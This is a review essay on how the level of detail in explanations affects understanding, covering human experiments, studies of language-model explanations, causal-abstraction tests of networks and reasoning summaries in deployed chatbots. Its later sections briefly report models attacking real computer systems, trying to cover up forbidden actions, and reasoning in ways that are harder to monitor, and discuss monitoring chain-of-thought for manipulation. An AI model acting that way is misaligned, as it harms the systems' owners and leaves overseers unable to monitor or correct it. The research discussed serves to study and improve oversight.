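The imbalance between the groups is also a worry. Saribatur and colleagues attribute it to random assignment in real time, but if each group had been equally likely, chance would almost never have put 44 people in one of them. Of the 157 people who started, 54 didn't finish. If people dropped out of some groups more often than others, those who remained may not have been comparable. (The paper gives a final sample of 99, but the four groups add up to 97.)

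The benefit of clustering, if it is real, may come from extra information about the rule rather than from less detail. People who read "water or mud" knew that mud counts, while people who read only "water" had to guess unless the other example happened to live in mud. A fairer test of abstraction would give both groups the same information.

### Diagrams that fit the decision

Saribatur and colleagues could tell what was irrelevant because they had written all the test cases. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) had the same advantage in *Less is more*, a series of experiments on everyday decisions. Participants saw diagrams in which arrows connected causes to effects, then chose the best of four suggestions for somebody with a goal such as saving money or raising funds for a cat's dental surgery.

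In one experiment with 300 people and twelve topics, people answered correctly 73 percent of the time with a diagram that showed only the causes relevant to the question. With a full diagram of twelve items, they answered correctly 60 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than the 59 percent with no diagram. In another experiment, adding two items to the short diagrams reduced accuracy from 75 to 63 percent, even though the additions could have helped people rule out a wrong answer.

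However, when Kleinberg and Marsh coloured the relevant part of the full diagrams orange and left everything else in place, accuracy rose to 81 percent, compared with 65 percent for the same diagrams without colour. People's main difficulty seems to have been finding the part that mattered, rather than the complexity of the diagrams.

Both the short diagrams and the orange ones also revealed much of the answer. The correct suggestion was the one that best matched the diagram, and the short diagram contained only the causes that led to that suggestion. Whoever drew the short diagram had to know the decision and the right answer in advance. Earlier work by the same group, *How causal information affects decisions* (2020), used simple diagrams that covered more than one decision. People with experience of the topic who saw these diagrams made worse decisions, and were less confident in them,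 than people who had no diagram.

Shortening a diagram can also change which cause people act on. In one question, Daniel is overweight and likes to watch television and cook at weekends. Two of the suggestions for him were to skip the food advertisements and to add vegetables to his recipes. With the full diagram, 85 percent of people chose the vegetables and 12 percent chose to skip the advertisements. When the diagram showed only that advertisements affect diet and diet affects weight, 55 percent chose the vegetables and 44 percent chose to skip the advertisements. Neither answer is clearly wrong, but people who saw the short diagram couldn't tell from it that advertisements were one influence among many.

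### Treating symptoms or root causes

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that a detailed diagram could only hinder people in studies like these, since they just had to find the right item in it. Müller therefore designed a task in which several options would work and only the mechanism showed which would work for longest.

The 47 participants chose treatments for problems in horses' hooves. For example, an overlong hoof wall acts as a lever and tears the neighbouring tissue, and bacteria then infect the tear. Disinfecting the tear treats the symptom, but the infection will return within days unless someone trims the hoof. Each participant watched a 12-minute introduction, then rated six treatments from −5 to 5 for each of five problems and chose the best one for each.

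Of the six treatments, one fixed the symptom, two dealt with a root cause close to the damage, and one dealt with a deeper cause elsewhere on the hoof. The other two were useless or harmful. One of the two treatments for a cause close to the damage had a side effect that participants could not have known about. The amount of information about the treatments varied between problems. The table shows how many people chose each kind of treatment.

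| Information about each treatment | Symptom | Nearby root cause | Distant root cause | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether it helps or harms | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Plus the key mechanism | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Plus every step of the mechanism | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Plus other influences on the hoof | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

Contrary to Müller's expectation, people didn't turn away from treating symptoms as they learned more about the mechanism. Symptom treatment was least popular when people knew only whether each treatment helped or harmed. The extra detail mainly led people to treat distant root causes instead of nearby ones. Müller didn't test these differences for significance, and the gap between 18 and 22 is only four people.

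The ratings followed a similar pattern. When people knew only the names, they rated symptom treatments 3.2 on average and distant treatments −0.4. Once they knew which treatments helped, the averages were 4.1 and 3.4. When they were given every step of the mechanism, the difference was no longer significant, but the average for distant treatments had barely risen, to 3.5. Adding information about the other influences on the hoof lowered the ratings of all the helpful treatments.

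Part of the problem may be that the better treatments had longer explanations. Disinfection worked in one step, while a distant treatment took seven or eight. Some participants said they preferred the one-step treatment because it seemed the most direct, and others had mainly checked whether a diagram showed help or harm. A complete account of a long mechanism may make a good treatment look unreliable, because any of its steps could fail.

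It is also unclear whether choosing disinfection was a mistake. Müller acknowledges that an infected hoof needs disinfecting whatever else is done. Participants judged how suitable each treatment was for solving the problem, and nobody told them to look for a lasting solution. They could have understood the mechanism perfectly and still dealt with the infection first. Asking which hoof would be infected again next month would have tested their understanding more directly.

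### Children and a car engine

Many adults expect children to get little from detailed explanations of mechanisms. In *No guts, no glory*, Chuey, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) asked 41 adults at what age most children would understand videos on 22 topics. On average, the adults gave the highest age, just over 12, to a video about how a car engine works, ranking it above *Game of Thrones*.

The researchers then showed a seven-minute video about engines to children aged 6 to 9. It used footage made for adults learning a trade, with a new commentary, and included more than a hundred parts. Sixty children took a test straight afterwards, sixty took it a week later, and sixty took it without seeing the video.

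The children who had seen the video could name an average of 4.4 out of five parts straight afterwards and 4.0 a week later, compared with 1.9 for children who hadn't seen it. Those who had seen it were also better at working out which part moves which.

A harder test required children to draw conclusions that the commentary never stated. They heard two people talk about engines and had to pick the real expert. For example, one person said that when one part goes faster, all the others have to go faster too. The other said that some parts have to slow down to save energy. There were six such pairs, so guessing would get 3 right on average. Children averaged 4.1 straight after the video, 3.5 after a week and 2.7 without the video.

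The older children benefited most. Without the video, 8- and 9-year-olds did worse than chance, apparently because the wrong statements sounded sensible to them. After watching it, they did better on two of the three principles in the test. A week later, they kept a clear advantage only on the principle that the parts speed up and slow down together. The younger children improved only on that principle, and only immediately after the video.

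Chuey and colleagues argue that adults underestimate what children gain from mechanistic detail. Their results show that children can learn from a very detailed video, and none of the 120 who watched it asked to stop. But they compared the video only with no video, and a two-minute cartoon that showed the parts speeding up together might have taught the same principle as well or better. The adults also estimated when most children would *understand* such a video, and the children's average score of 3.5 out of 6 a week later doesn't prove those estimates wrong.

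### The music recommender of 2013

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), an early study of AI explanations, compared several levels of detail. The researchers built a program that recommended songs, then varied two properties of its explanations. *Soundness*, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation covers.

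The program found 15 people whose tastes were similar to the user's and collected the artists they listened to. It then combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, to choose songs by those artists. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. The medium ones showed one simplified tree, and the least sound ones showed a single feature. The most complete explanations described all 15 similar listeners, gave the program's confidence in each song and included a flow chart of the whole process.

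In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 people listened to songs recommended by a program, with explanations on paper beside them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had picked it. Their scores depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the program. People with the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, while most of those with explanations of medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people.

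This is the clearest result against a middle level in any of these experiments, but it comes from groups of four or five people. The medium explanations also left out the flow chart. Half of the people who consulted it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. So the medium group may have done badly because it lacked the flow chart rather than because it had a medium amount of information.

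Detail about how the program selected songs didn't help without the rest of the explanation. People who saw the real trees but little else had some of the lowest scores, and those who saw the trees asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the others. People who saw an oversimplified explanation, with only one feature per song, trusted their explanations least, and one of them couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness.

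Kulesza and colleagues didn't test a group without explanations. Later studies have, and they have also used larger samples and questions with definite answers. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues, 2025) tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. Participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which one the system recommended. Some received no explanation, some received a one-sentence explanation, such as that the restaurant had the highest total rating, and some received the sentence with a bar chart.

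After six practice rounds, participants predicted recommendations, worked out what would change a recommendation and looked for errors. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Say what would change it | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Spot an error | 82% | 91% | 84% |

Neither overall accuracy nor people's ratings of their own understanding differed significantly between the groups. Scores were slightly higher with the sentence than with the other two on every task, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rule the system used to combine the friends' ratings had a larger effect. People understood some rules better than others, with or without an explanation.

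This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, because the systems were so different. The friends' ratings were on the screen, so people could work out the restaurant rule from a few examples, but nobody could work out the votes of 100 decision trees that way. The researcher's questions after every song also gave people a reason to study the explanations, which most users of a recommender don't have. The later study does rule out a general expectation that adding an explanation, or adding a chart to one, will improve understanding.

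### When detail is worth having

The amount of detail predicts performance poorly across these experiments. Whether the detail includes information that the task requires and that people couldn't have found themselves matters more. The flow chart in the music study and the words "or mud" both added such information, while the restaurant chart mostly repeated what people could already see.

In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the useful explanations weren't necessarily much longer than the empty ones. An empty explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The useful one was that the person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments. A reader can apply this link between a longer lifespan and later filing to the next person. The average error in the test was 2.5 years with the useful explanations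 and 3.1 years with the empty ones.

Surplus detail can also slow people down. According to a review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants found that people responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables or introduced more new concepts. Saribatur and colleagues also found that people answered faster when explanations had less detail, but they timed answers to new cases after the explanations had been removed. Their result therefore measures how easily people could apply what they had read, not how long they took to read it.

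In *Less is more*, readers were less accurate when the diagrams included more detail, but the success of the orange colouring suggests that diagrams can keep the full information if readers can tell where to look.

### Whether satisfaction follows performance

People in the flower study who read the clustered explanations classified more cases correctly, but they didn't rate their explanations as more useful or feel significantly more confident. They had some sense of which answers were right, as their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for incorrect ones. But they couldn't judge whether another explanation would have helped them more, because each person saw only one kind.

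Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose a diagram for each decision. People chose "just the basics" 42 percent of the time, the basics plus a little extra 23 percent, all the information 14 percent, and no information the rest of the time. This is some of the better evidence that people prefer a moderate amount of detail, although in Kinney and Lombrozo's game most players took the fuller note card if it cost no more. Accuracy was 80 percent with the basics, 77 percent with a little extra, 70 percent with everything and 65 percent with nothing. But people chose for themselves, so those who asked for everything may have been the ones who found the questions hard. People who felt more confident about the topics also did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.15).

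In the music study, trust was highest among people with the fullest explanations, who also understood the program best. People who understood the program better tended to be slightly less satisfied with the songs. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that people who dislike their recommendations have more reason to learn how the program works.

Shymanski and colleagues found that people who did better in the test were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Their liking for the AI agent and its explanations was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). The first two correlations may not show that people know when an explanation has worked, because participants gave these ratings after the test, in which they had seen their error and their bonus after every answer. A good bonus gave them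 reason to think well of the practice and the explanations, even if the explanations they received had been empty.

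## Whether language models' explanations let people predict them

Users can check a chatbot's explanation of an answer by asking a slightly different question and seeing whether the explanation led them to expect the new answer. This test, called counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps people simulate the AI itself.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give an example in which someone asks a model whether dolphins swim. The model says yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The person then predicts how the model will answer when asked whether starfish swim. The explanation implies that it will say yes. If it says no, the explanation has led the person to a wrong prediction, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

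An explanation's level of abstraction affects how many of a model's answers people can predict from it. "All aquatic animals swim" implies an answer for thousands of species, while "dolphins swim by beating their tails" implies few answers about anything but dolphins. Limpijankit and colleagues call the variety of questions an explanation applies to its *generality*, and the share of the resulting predictions that are right its *precision*. The explanation about aquatic animals is very general, but it would be imprecise if the model correctly answers that many of them crawl or stay in one place.

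### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

In January 2026, Hong and Roth published a test of this kind with 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. The volunteers saw yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and predicted how it would answer changed versions of those questions. In the first phase they saw only GPT-4's original answer, and in the second they also saw its explanation.

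With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question. For example, one volunteer read that certain programmes give free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer to a question about how many students can count on getting lunch. When the new question was nearly the same as the old one, volunteers usually predicted correctly without an explanation.

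Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. On questions that altered a premise, such as whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher, people were right 36 percent of the time without an explanation and 40 percent with one. Both figures are below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Sometimes a detail in the explanation misled people. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer assumed that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

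### Why AI judges seem to benefit more

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two AI judges, whose accuracy improved much more than the volunteers' did, by about 31 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

Most of the improvement came from the judges guessing more often. In one set of questions, the weaker judge guessed 59 percent of the time without an explanation and 91 percent of the time with one. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 82 to 88 percent. The explanations seem to have led the judges to guess more readily, much as they made people more confident.

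AI judges are also a poor substitute for people on this task. On the questions that both answered, the judge's prediction matched the volunteer's about 60 percent of the time, while random guesses would match half the time. Most of the larger tests use only AI judges, so they measure how much predictive information an explanation contains but not whether a person would extract it.

### A more favourable result

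The best evidence that models' explanations are informative comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. The other question in the pair described another person from the same data who differed in at most two respects. Five AI models predicted each answer with and without the explanation.

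Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for instance, the normalised gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models had normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent, so explanations from the model with the largest gain eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors.

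To find out whether this depended on a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better in all five model families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, where the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information about why someone might give that answer, which any competent model could have supplied.

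The results differ from the volunteers' partly because the tasks were different. An explanation that a patient's age and chest pain suggested heart disease applies directly to another patient of a different age. Predicting answers to general-knowledge questions often requires further facts. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

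More capable predictors may also gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth used two judges, and the stronger one gained less. Mayne and colleagues note that their predictors were not the most capable models available.

### Varying the detail

Few of these tests vary how much detail the explanations give. The most direct comparison is in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), in which three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An AI judge then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from a program that identifies which parts of a passage most influenced the answer, and others came from the models themselves. The table gives the average change in the judge's accuracy.

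| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence, plus its key word | +8.6 |
| Model's short justification after answering | +3.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten more fluently | +2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

A single word was too little to be useful. Three sentences were better than one (a gain of 16.9 points), which suggests that more detail helps. But quoting a sentence and also picking out its key word helped less than quoting the sentence alone. The word was already in the sentence, so picking it out added only emphasis and may have drawn the judge's attention away from the rest. The fluent rewrite also did badly, perhaps because it lost some of the content.

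The step-by-step reasoning may have helped the judge mainly by describing the passage. Reading one model's reasoning also considerably improved the judge's predictions of a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning, for example, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18. A reader therefore learns less about Llama in particular than the 24-point gain suggests.

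In their January study, Hong and Roth had found no advantage for step-by-step reasoning, which produced slightly smaller gains than justifications written afterwards. The results may differ because the general-knowledge questions in that study didn't come with a passage for the reasoning to describe.

Limpijankit and colleagues compared two tasks that call for different levels of abstraction. GPT-4 gave abstract explanations for news summaries, saying for example that a summary should include the key event. For medical advice, it gave specific explanations that linked a patient's symptoms to suggested treatments. Student annotators then checked whether GPT-4's responses to new articles and new patients fitted its explanations. The abstract explanations had a precision of 81 to 89 percent, compared with 51 to 59 percent for the specific ones, and also applied to a wider variety of cases.

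This result may not support abstraction, because the task changed along with the level of abstraction. Small changes in a medical question can change the right advice. If a patient who gets chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice should change, whatever the model said before. The abstract explanations were also easy for the model to follow, since almost any summary of a news story includes the key event. Readers would probably have expected that without an explanation, but the study didn't test this because it had no condition without explanations.

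### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations more directly. Participants estimated the probability that a model's current answer was correct, which is what users usually have to judge, rather than predicting its next answer. In the main experiment on length, 179 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to difficult questions. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

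People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence that there was no difference.

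Every answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The experimenters varied these statements regardless of the model's actual confidence, and people relied on them heavily, which made the task harder than usual. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the score was about 0.59 to 0.60, still well below the score of about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

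Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the stated uncertainty roughly matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the ordinary explanations, so brief statements of uncertainty helped them more than longer explanations did.

These models are now old, and later ones make fewer mistakes. But studies that rely on people's ratings can't show whether newer models still have the problem. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of technical charts about other AI systems' decisions. Among 128 people, adding these explanations to the charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. They didn't test whether the explanations helped people predict those systems better.

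### Which explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

Explanations can do harm when they make people accept wrong answers. In May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared several types of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

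Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong. The table gives false trust for everyone, for people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, and for people who said they couldn't solve it. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers people accepted.

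| Explanation | False trust, everyone | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 43.6% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 41.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 35.7% | 45.9% | 46.9% |

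Among people who thought they might solve the problem, the summary of the model's reasoning produced more false trust than any other explanation, though less than seeing the answer alone. Arguments for and against the answer produced the least. The result for summaries matters because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary rather than the full reasoning.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest without an explanation in all three columns. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. The last column gives their conclusion some support, because people accepted more of the wrong answers after reading a one-sided argument than after reading none, but the difference is only about four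 answers in a hundred. Even the advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation, about seven in a hundred, could be due to chance in groups of this size.

The full reasoning, which was much more detailed than the summary, made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. With the full reasoning, they accepted 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 66 percent with the summary, and slightly more of the wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60 percent of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 56 percent with the summary.

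People's ratings of the explanations didn't match how much the explanations helped them. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning 57 percent of the time, although they judged answers slightly better with the full reasoning. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 67 percent correctly. If a reader can't follow the reasoning, that may be a sign that it contains a mistake.

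### A well-pitched explanation can be false

An explanation can have the right amount of detail and still misdescribe the model. Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. This explanation is a good length and names one specific consideration. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

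Depending on the model, 6 to 15 percent of the question pairs had such an explanation, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Some of these errors come from randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for this reason that a single run is poor evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. To measure the effect of randomness, Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer repeatedly and calculated how well someone would do if they always knew the model's most likely answer. The normalised gain would have been 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for the other, compared with about 35 percent from their explanations, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

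*Would this change your answer?* gives an example of an explanation supported by experiments. Google's model Gemma was describing a short piece of code that picks a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't.

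"The names suggested a range" is therefore a moderately abstract explanation of the error. It covers "upper" and "lower" as well as "max" and "min", just as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. "Gemma slipped up in the arithmetic" is just as short and at least as easy to believe, but it doesn't explain why the mistake nearly disappeared when the names changed and the arithmetic stayed the same. A reader couldn't tell which of the two to accept from their level of detail.

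*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning, whether or not people find it convincing. Mayne and colleagues use a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior. An explanation can meet the second standard without meeting the first. For example, someone who knows that a network adds three numbers can predict every answer it gives, even if they are wrong about the order in which it adds them. Finding out the order requires intervening inside the network.

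### Testing a description against the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately simplifies a detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. Researchers can read all of a network's numbers, so they already know every low-level fact about it. They need to know whether a simple description that people can understand is true to those facts or is a "just-so" story.

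The test compares two routes to the same place. One can intervene on the network, let it run and then translate the result into the terms of the simple description. Or one can translate first, make the matching intervention on the simple description and work out what follows. The description passes if both routes always give the same result:

τ(Solve(*L* after *i*)) = Solve(*H* after ω(*i*)), for every intervention *i* being considered

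*L* is the low-level network and *H* is the high-level description. "Solve" means finding the values of all the variables, τ translates the network's values into the description's, and ω translates the intervention. The condition resembles the one Saribatur and colleagues use for simplifying rules, but it also covers interventions.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The proposed description is that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to that sum. If this is true, some group of artificial neurons inside the network should carry the sum of the first two. The test goes like this:

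1. Give the network 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Give it 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of the neurons that supposedly carry the first sum. According to the description, this activity represents 4 + 5, or 9.
3. Give the network 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with the description's prediction. With the first sum set to 9 and the third number still 3, the network should output 12.

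An output of 12 fits the description but doesn't establish it. Suppose the network instead adds the last two numbers first, and the chosen neurons carry that sum. The recorded activity then represents 5 + 6, or 11, and adding the 1 from the other input also gives 12. Recording the activity from 4, 5 and 9 would distinguish the two descriptions, because the output would still be 12 under the proposed description but 1 + 14, or 15, under the rival.

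The test therefore requires the outputs to match for all million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. The neurons that supposedly carry the third number must also pass. If everything matches, the description is true of how the network works, not only of the answers it gives.

Real networks seldom match perfectly, so researchers report the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls interchange intervention accuracy. In a case study, Geiger, Lu and colleagues examined two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network that got 88 percent correct on new sentences partly followed the logical steps they had proposed, while the one that got 46 percent correct showed no sign of those steps.

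### The limits of the test

Researchers have to think of the simple description before they can test it, which is easy for a network that adds three numbers and much harder for a chatbot that recommends a treatment. They also have to find the neurons that correspond to each part of the description, so a test may fail only because they looked in the wrong place. And they need access to the network's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

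The rules for translating between the network and the description cause a deeper problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, translation rules of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. In practice, complex translations achieved over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random settings, which hadn't learned anything, so the accuracy evidently came from the translation rather than the network. Allowing only simple, linear translations avoids this, but then the test can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way.

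Passing the test doesn't show that a description has the right level of detail, either. "It outputs the sum of the three numbers" is true of the adding network, but so are an account of which two numbers it adds first and a complete list of the network's numbers and operations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that such a list typically gives people no understanding of the principles behind a network's behaviour. A user who only wants to predict the next total needs the first description, while an engineer investigating why the network sometimes ignores the third number probably needs the second.

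## Detail in deployed AI systems and in law

Companies that make chatbots have had to choose a level of detail without waiting for the research. Their models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, but Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users only a summary.

### Summaries of reasoning

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it explained why it hid the full text of the model's reasoning from users. It had weighed the user's experience, its own competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating the user. Training a model to keep its reasoning presentable might teach it to leave out what a monitor needs to see, so OpenAI preferred not to do this. But reasoning that hadn't been trained this way might be unsuitable to show users, which was a reason to hide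 the full text.

Anthropic showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With Claude 4, in May, it began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning. It said only about 5 percent of the reasoning was long enough to need this, so users still usually saw all of it.

Only one of OpenAI's reasons for showing a summary, the user's experience, concerns how much detail helps a reader. A company that wants to keep its model's reasoning from competitors would show a summary even if users understood the full text better. So the common use of summaries is weak evidence that they give the right amount of detail.

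A summary of a model's reasoning also differs from a moderately abstract explanation, which keeps only what made a difference to the answer. Written reasoning can include dead ends and repeated checks alongside the considerations that settled the answer. A summarizer would have to know which steps made the difference, and the text alone doesn't establish that.

Little is publicly known about how often users open these summaries or read them to the end. Palod and colleagues showed people the reasoning directly and paid them for correct judgements. Someone who wants a recipe or code has less reason to read it.

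### Layered explanations

A company can offer several levels of detail through a *layered explanation*, a short answer that the reader can expand. The householder would first read that the heater and the kettle had overloaded the circuit. One click would show the watts and amperes, and a second would explain the physics of the fuse. This suits readers who want different amounts of detail. It also helps someone whose question changes, such as the householder who later wonders about the heater's 750-watt setting.

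Some of the earlier experiments support this design. When Kleinberg and Marsh let people choose a diagram, no single level of detail attracted a majority, and their orange colouring helped people without removing any detail. Participants in Blom and colleagues' study valued the inference rules, which were in footnotes that readers could skip.

But a layered explanation only helps people who realise they need the next layer. The short diagram about Daniel's weight didn't show that anything important was missing, and a button marked "more detail" wouldn't have shown people that the detail mattered to their choice. Readers may also assume that a fact left out of the first layer is irrelevant, as Kinney and Lombrozo's work on teachers and schools suggests. People who would rather avoid mental effort will often stop at the first layer.

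So someone still has to decide how much to put in the first layer. It would probably help if the first layer said what the next one is for, as in "The heater and the kettle overloaded the circuit. If you want to use a lower heat setting, check the figures." This is a guess based on why people might not open the next layer. None of these experiments compared a layered explanation with a single-level one on the same task.

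### Translating a network's activity into words

Specialists at an AI company can study the network itself as well as its written reasoning, but even they have moved away from complete explanations. The team at Anthropic that studies the insides of the company's models had aimed to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

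One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult to produce. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of the work without words, a summary of the written reasoning will leave out more of it. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey says that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which features of the situation drove its decision. An investigator can often answer such questions about particular events without a complete account of the network.

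The team has had more success with translating a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one method. It uses two copies of the model under study and trains them together:

1. Researchers record the model's activity at some point in a text, as a long list of numbers.
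2. The first copy turns the list into a description in ordinary language.
3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

The second copy can succeed only if the description preserves information about the activity, but the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. If the activity represents a nurse who works nights, the description "a doctor who works nights" might still let the second copy rebuild most of the list, but it would give a reader a specific, believable detail that is false. If such errors are common, the gist of a description is more trustworthy than its details.

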